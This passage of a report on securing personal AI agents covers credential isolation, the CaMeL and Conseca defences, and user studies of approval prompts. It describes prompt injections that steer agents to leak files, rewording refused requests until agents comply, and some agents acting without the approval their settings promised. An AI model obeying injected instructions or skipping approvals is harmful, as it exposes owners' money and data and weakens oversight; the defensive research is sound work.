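A one-time card number keeps the real number secret and limits how the agent can spend. When Muse shops on a new website, Stripe's Link creates a number that works for one merchant, one amount and a limited period. A thief who steals the number can't use it in another shop, and neither can a hijacked agent. The agent could still buy the wrong item from that merchant or have it sent to the wrong address.

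The one-time number also makes no difference on websites where the owner has already saved a card. According to UncoverAlpha, Muse asks the owner to approve every purchase on those sites and shows the exact details. Protection then depends on the owner checking those details rather than on a limit built into the card number. An owner who wants the stronger protection of the one-time number can delete saved cards from the shopping accounts the agent uses.

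Websites could put similar limits on passwords. A travel website, for example, might issue a login that allows one booking under $400 and expires at midnight. Delegated access can already work this way, but only if the website builds the option.

### Working out permissions from the task

Most owners won't list the accounts their agent can reach before asking it to rent a car, so researchers have tried using software to work out the necessary permissions from the owner's request.

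In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian propose Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task. The model receives the owner's request and other trusted information, but no web pages or messages from strangers. For a request to tidy up old invoices, the policy might let the agent move files within one folder but not delete or email them. Ordinary software then checks each action against the policy, which people can also read. Unlike the model that Wu and colleagues trained on people's past choices, Conseca doesn't copy an owner's habit of granting too much access. But the model that writes the policy can misjudge the task.

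Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took a stricter approach with CaMeL, a system they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models with different access. If an owner asks it to find a flight confirmation and rent a car for the same dates, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The first model sees only the owner's request. It writes a short program that searches the mail, extracts the dates and makes the booking.
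2. The second model reads the confirmation and returns the dates. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction in the email can't make it send or buy anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks a policy that depends on those origins. For instance, it might refuse to send a private document to an address that came from a stranger's email.

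An attacker who writes the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that chose the steps never received the email. The attacker could still supply false information, such as the wrong dates. The policies in the last step are meant to catch the most dangerous cases.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an unprotected system completed 84%. Completing about one-twelfth fewer tasks seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent with access to a bank account, but might not be for one that only suggests restaurants.

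The guarantee covers only what the surrounding software enforces. A hostile email can still make a summary misleading, and somebody has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL also has trouble when the plan depends on something the first model isn't allowed to read. If the owner says "do whatever my landlord's email asks", the first model can't write the program in advance.

### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

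People often want an agent for that sort of open-ended job. An owner who asks Muse to sell a car for a good price can't list the buyers in advance, and one who wants it to notice forgotten commitments can't say which messages contain them. Limits strict enough to prevent any surprise would also prevent much of the help that Ulanoff and Wang described.

But owners can limit the consequences without predicting every step. A seller could set a minimum price, keep their home address out of the agent's reach and let it negotiate freely. An agent that looks for forgotten commitments could have wide access for reading but no browser and no way to contact anyone except its owner. If it found an unpaid bill, a second agent with access to a payment card could pay it without seeing the rest of the mail. Dividing the work helps only if the first agent passes on just a few checked facts, such as the amount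 and the payee, because its message could otherwise contain a hidden instruction for the second agent.

An agent can also start with little access and ask for more when it needs it, as Voorhees's Dot did. The owner can then judge the specific purpose of each request. But if the extra permissions stay in place afterwards, the agent's access will grow with every unusual task.

### A hidden password and an open account

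The strongest objection to surrogate credentials is that an attacker may not need the password. An attacker who can manipulate the agent can get it to use the account for them, even if the agent never sees the password.

Kevin Gosschalk, whose company Arkose Labs sells software for detecting automated visitors, tested this boundary on a real account. *Population Two Arrives* includes Muse's explanation that it had no connector for United Airlines but could use its browser and insert the stored login. Muse then booked a flight. Gosschalk praises Muse and Instinct for storing credentials separately, but notes that the resulting session is "fully, legitimately authenticated".

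Both agents refused to apply for a credit card because it meant handling details such as a Social Security number, but they were willing to log in to Gosschalk's bank account and transfer money, with a warning to check the amounts. Gosschalk thinks this is almost backwards, because a bank transfer is often harder to reverse than a card application. In some scenarios, rewording a refused request several times got the agents to comply. Gosschalk gives no success rates and has a commercial interest in persuading websites that they can't rely on an agent's own safeguards. Still, the bank example shows that even a well-protected password can give an agent access to an account with very few limits on what it can do there.

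Hiding the password is still worthwhile. A thief with a stolen password can use it from anywhere, try it on other websites and perhaps lock the owner out by changing it. An attacker who controls only the agent has to act through it. The Sentinel may block a request, the owner may notice the attack in the activity record, and the owner can disconnect the agent. In the best case, misuse ends when the attacker loses control of the agent, and the owner doesn't have to change dozens of passwords. But an agent that can change an account's password or recovery address could give an attacker lasting access, so it should have to ask the owner before doing either.

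Gosschalk also points out that when a credential service fills in the login form, nobody types the password, so the website loses the typing patterns that help it distinguish customers from thieves. The service can therefore protect the owner's password but make it harder for a bank to protect the account.

### Services that offer only broad access

Owners often can't limit an agent's access as much as they want to. Gmail's permission for reading messages covers the whole mailbox and can't be restricted to mail from one airline or from the past week. On most shopping websites, the only way to give an agent access is through the customer's ordinary login.

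Services can offer narrower permissions, as Google Drive does with a scope that limits an app to files the app created or the user chose to open with it. An owner can therefore share one travel document with an agent without exposing years of tax returns. Email services could similarly limit an agent to a single folder or sender, although an agent looking for a lost message would still need to search more widely.

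Until services offer such options, an agent's maker can add its own limits, as Meta does by filtering login links out of email. But the filter, like an agent's own read-only setting, leaves Gmail's broader permission in place. Using separate accounts or forwarding messages is clumsier, but it works even if the maker has made a mistake.

### Who runs the separate component

An owner who uses surrogate credentials does not have to trust the language model with passwords, but does have to trust whoever runs the credential store, which for Muse is Meta. SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton said Meta's policies forbid looking inside an owner's virtual machine, but acknowledged that the company could technically do so. Meta plans a version with a key that only the owner holds, which would remove much of this concern if outside auditors can confirm that it works as Meta describes.

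With 1Password, the agent's maker doesn't need to keep a permanent copy of every password, though its browser still handles each login and stays signed in afterwards. The owner also has to trust two companies' security instead of one.

A credential store is much simpler than a language model. It holds a secret and releases it for an approved purpose, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test a model's response to every possible email. The Sentinel is harder to verify because it is an agent and has to judge what a request means. When it isn't sure, it asks the owner, so Muse's security depends partly on how carefully owners read those questions.

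## Confirmation steps and whether people use them well

A confirmation step holds one action until the owner approves it. An agent renting a car, for example, may fill in the booking form but can't submit it without approval. Owners also have other controls that are easy to confuse with a confirmation step. When they first connect an account, they consent to a kind of access, usually before they know what the agent will do with it. They may set a standing rule, such as "never delete email", which settles many future decisions at once. They can also review the agent's work afterwards, when it's too late to stop a payment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, adds planning the work with the agent and watching it as it runs.

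Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is a poor substitute for confirming them beforehand. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they read through the steps an agent had taken. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what agents had produced, but often didn't find the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they caught few defects as on tasks where they caught many. A confirmation step comes before the harm, but the owner still has to recognise a problem, often from a few lines on a phone.

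### What a request should show

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists payments, deletions, permission changes, messages to other people and anything involving credentials as actions that need an explicit policy. High-impact actions should generally wait for approval, while an agent can browse ordinary pages and leave a log for someone to check later. Some systems also let people correct an action instead of refusing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand control back so that a person can change the details.

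If the car-rental agent asks only "Complete booking?", its owner learns almost nothing. A useful request would include the action (paying for a three-day rental), the recipient, the amount and the source of the instruction (the message the owner sent that morning). It would also show whether the owner can undo the action, for instance by cancelling free of charge until Thursday. The source matters because an instruction that came from a web page rather than the owner may be a prompt injection.

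*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the confirmation prompt told users too little, often because it showed a technical command but not what the command would do to their files.

Even a complete description of one action may not show the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that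 sending it breaks the user's instruction.

To find out what reviewers need to see, researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of request. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions were harmful.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
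| The same, plus the user's instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version quoted the user's instruction and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It didn't label the action a violation, so people still had to compare the two themselves.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information helped further, because each version had only 20 users and the estimated difference ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. People took about 40% longer to answer requests that showed the exact action than those that gave the short description, and at least twice as long to answer the two fullest versions, which matters to someone who gets dozens of requests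 a day.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent. A careful user would approve most of a good agent's requests, because most would be reasonable. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show approval fatigue, the decline in attention as people face more requests, though people often cite such figures as evidence of it.

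Suppose two owners each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and each approves 930.

| | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful owner | 930 of 990 | 0 of 10 | 93% |
| Careless owner | 921 of 990 | 9 of 10 | 93% |

The careful owner turned down 60 harmless requests for ordinary reasons, such as an inconvenient appointment time. The overall approval rate can't distinguish this owner from one who let through nine of the ten harmful actions. An owner who refused only the harmful requests would have approved 99%. The figure to measure is therefore the share of harmful requests that people approve, which requires someone to judge which requests were harmful.

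Hossain and colleagues measured that share, and their results suggest that there could be a serious problem despite the 93% figure. If 1% of requests were harmful and people behaved as they did with the short description, they would approve about 91% of all requests, including more than half of the harmful ones. With the most informative version, for every 1,000 requests, they would stop about three more harmful ones but also refuse about 58 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those three would have done. Real owners may also be less suspicious than these volunteers, who faced a harmful request half the time.

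Companies can also reduce the number of requests. Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts after it set fixed boundaries within which Claude Code could work without asking. The same reduction would cut the 1,000 requests in the example above to 160. If the boundaries made the other 840 actions harmless, all ten harmful requests would be among the 160, so one in every 16 requests would be harmful instead of one in every 100. The 84% figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining requests more carefully, but they have more time and reason to do so.

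### Approval, automated review or standing rules

Standing rules seem like a way to reduce requests while leaving the owner in charge. In August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared them with two alternatives in an experiment with 113 people who lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant that sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans.

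Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks. The assistant offered to call the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly about the trip, and read the participant's bank transactions and private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a language model had referred to them after reviewing all of them in advance. The third group first chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. A few harmless actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

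| | Approving every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Extra actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of extra actions. After adjustment, their share was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action. It was also about 15 points lower than the automated-review group's, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. People who wrote rules got fewer requests than those asked to approve everything, but didn't reliably save time over such a short day. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

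The rules did little because participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. They chose "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. The "ask first" rules sent 199 extra actions back to participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 extra actions ran automatically. All the private-data actions in the simulated day were unnecessary, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, so it was reasonable not to rule these actions out.

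Participants who wrote rules approved more of the extra actions they were asked about than the other groups did. Part of the gap may be a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for a category no longer saw those requests. But selection can't explain the overall result, because the 60% figure includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment didn't test why they approved more.

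The automated review referred all seven extra actions to participants, along with three that the task required. Participants approved almost half of the seven. Blocking everything the review referred would have stopped all the extra actions, but it would also have left the owner without a ride to the airport.

How worrying these approvals are depends on whether researchers judge them by the task or by what the owner wants. A participant could want to be asked before the airport ride was booked, even though booking it was part of the task. About 90% of those asked to approve a call to the airport did so, although it wasn't part of the task, presumably because they thought it useful. An owner who knowingly accepts an unexpected offer has authorised it, so it isn't overreach as defined earlier. The experiment may therefore overstate how often people failed to protect themselves.

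Some approvals conflicted with what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group was asked to approve a kind of action they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of these requests. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details or paid too little attention. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so an owner's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

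No real money or messages were at stake, and an 11-minute session is too short to produce much fatigue. The researcher recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended. The result was similar without them, though that left only 16 people in the group.

### The choices that products offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, July 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. Twelve tried to spare users from writing detailed rules, for example by accepting ordinary sentences or predicting what a user would want. Eleven expressed their rules in a precise, formal way. Twelve enforced decisions without relying on an AI model's judgement, either with ordinary software or by asking the user each time. No system fully achieved all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

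They also tested five commercial agents in May and June: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Users mostly had to choose between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer they couldn't easily see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and users couldn't approve any in advance. Its agent mode used a remote browser that had no permission settings, and it opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

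A setting's name could also mislead users. Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes decided that an action didn't need the user's approval, and in one test it created an email draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't make Claude ask every time. An unsent draft does little harm, but users couldn't tell from the setting which actions would wait for approval. Codex handled this better. Its automated reviewer was off by default, and users could turn it on, though only for all tools at once.

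Withdrawing permission was difficult in Claude Cowork. New sessions started without earlier permissions, but a reopened session still had access to the same folders, and Michael and Roesner found no way to remove that access within the app. Their survey shows that people can't use confirmation steps well if the product doesn't reliably provide them. It didn't cover Muse, Dots or Instinct, and the companies may have since changed the products it did cover.

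### How software practitioners decide

Professional programmers should be better than most people at judging an agent's requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

48% said they read confirmation requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. These habits are self-reported, and people tend to under-report carelessness.

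They did pay more attention to some requests, though. About 77% looked more closely when an agent wanted to change or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but people could still miss a harmful request that looks routine, like the one to send a file to the auditor.

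About 62% of the practitioners would never give an agent sensitive data, and 59% would never give it email or other personal information. Personal agents depend on this kind of access. The practitioners mostly used agents to write code, so they had less to gain from sharing their email. But their refusal also suggests that people who know how agents work may set stricter limits than the typical owner of a Muse or a Dot.

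A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. An owner who refuses to let an agent read a bank statement may mean that it should use another document, or that it should stay out of the owner's finances altogether. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify which they mean when they refuse.

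They also recommend showing whether an action can be undone, and warn companies against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Someone who has tapped "approve" 50 times may trust the agent, or may be tired and facing a deadline. A system that learned from those taps could give the agent permanent permission for something the person approved without paying attention.

### Whether a friendly voice lowers scrutiny

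An owner may judge a request less carefully when it comes from a familiar character in a chat than when it appears in a plain system window. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The permission experiments above varied what people saw or how often they had to decide, but not the agent's personality.

The closest evidence with people comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). They asked 303 people to complete tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email with help from agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Of those who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Participants who rated the agent as more trustworthy during a task noticed a problem 7% of the time, compared with 23% for those who trusted it less.

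This fits the idea that trust makes people less watchful, but noticing a problem would also make someone trust the agent less. In one of the paper's analyses, trust measured before the tasks predicted who noticed problems, but in another it did not. The trust question was also about whether the agent gave correct answers, which a plain tool could do as well as a friendly character. Reani and colleagues found that people who knew a lot about finance tended to see more risk in a chatbot's advice when the chatbot seemed more human to them, so a persona might make some owners more careful.

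Li and colleagues' results offer some support for separate warnings. When an alert interrupted the task after suspicious output, 25% of people noticed a problem. But the alert was also well timed and required a response, so the result doesn't show that it worked because it came from a separate source. It worked best when people could easily check the output. The share who noticed a problem rose from 6% to 40% in a cover-letter task, but only from 8% to 15% in a task comparing travel options. Alerts could also backfire, because people who still missed the problem often trusted the system more afterward.

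A direct test would show people the same harmful and harmless requests in the agent's usual voice or in neutral wording, and either in the chat or in a separate window. If people approved more of the harmful requests in the agent's usual voice, the persona would be weakening the confirmation step. If the voice made no difference but people approved fewer harmful requests in the separate window, companies could keep the persona and move the requests there.

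There is good reason to use a separate component whatever the test would find, because a hijacked agent can describe a harmful action as harmless. A component outside the agent, such as Muse's Sentinel, can take the recipient and amount from the action itself. It protects the owner only if it doesn't just repeat the agent's summary. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares approval text written by the agent with text taken from the action, using simulated approvers and language models in place of owners.

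### Fewer requests and the harm they can miss

The argument for asking people to confirm fewer actions is that their attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines one system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day and another that asks about 500. A reviewer who has approved 300 routine actions may approve a harmful one without reading it, so asking more often may not make a system safer. The paper's results come from a model of reviewers, not a study of real ones. Attackers could also exploit reviewers' limited attention. According to the Singapore Consensus, Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

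The simplest way to ask users for fewer confirmations is to require them only for expensive or irreversible actions. But small steps can also do lasting harm. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent gives its owner's address to a restaurant while trying to make a reservation. The attempt fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first one still has the address. Several harmless steps can also add up to harm. An agent might copy a salary from a payslip into a household budget, then a week later share the budget, salary included, with a flatmate.

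One compromise is for the agent to ask for confirmation at a few well-chosen points during a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks where they should save the most time, based on how likely the agent is to make a mistake and how much work the user would have to redo. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time. Because the model is designed to save time, it might not place a check before a step that is quick but can't be undone.

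Software can also keep track of small steps and ask the owner only when they add up to something the owner has ruled out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and compares every important action with the user's original instruction. They tested it on agents using two small language models, with 120 attacks on each. Without the monitor, the agents carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of the attacks. When it blocked suspicious actions, they did so in six and seven, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

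This suggests that software should enforce limits the owner has stated clearly, such as "summary totals only", and the owner should decide the cases the software can't settle. Agents could carry out small, reversible steps without asking, provided the software recorded them. Sharing private information would always count as important, even when no money was involved, because the owner can't take it back.

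The monitor needs a full record of what the agent has done, which may be hard to get when the agent works on other companies' websites. It detected 86% of the violations that built up over several steps when it had complete records, and 64% when it had partial ones.
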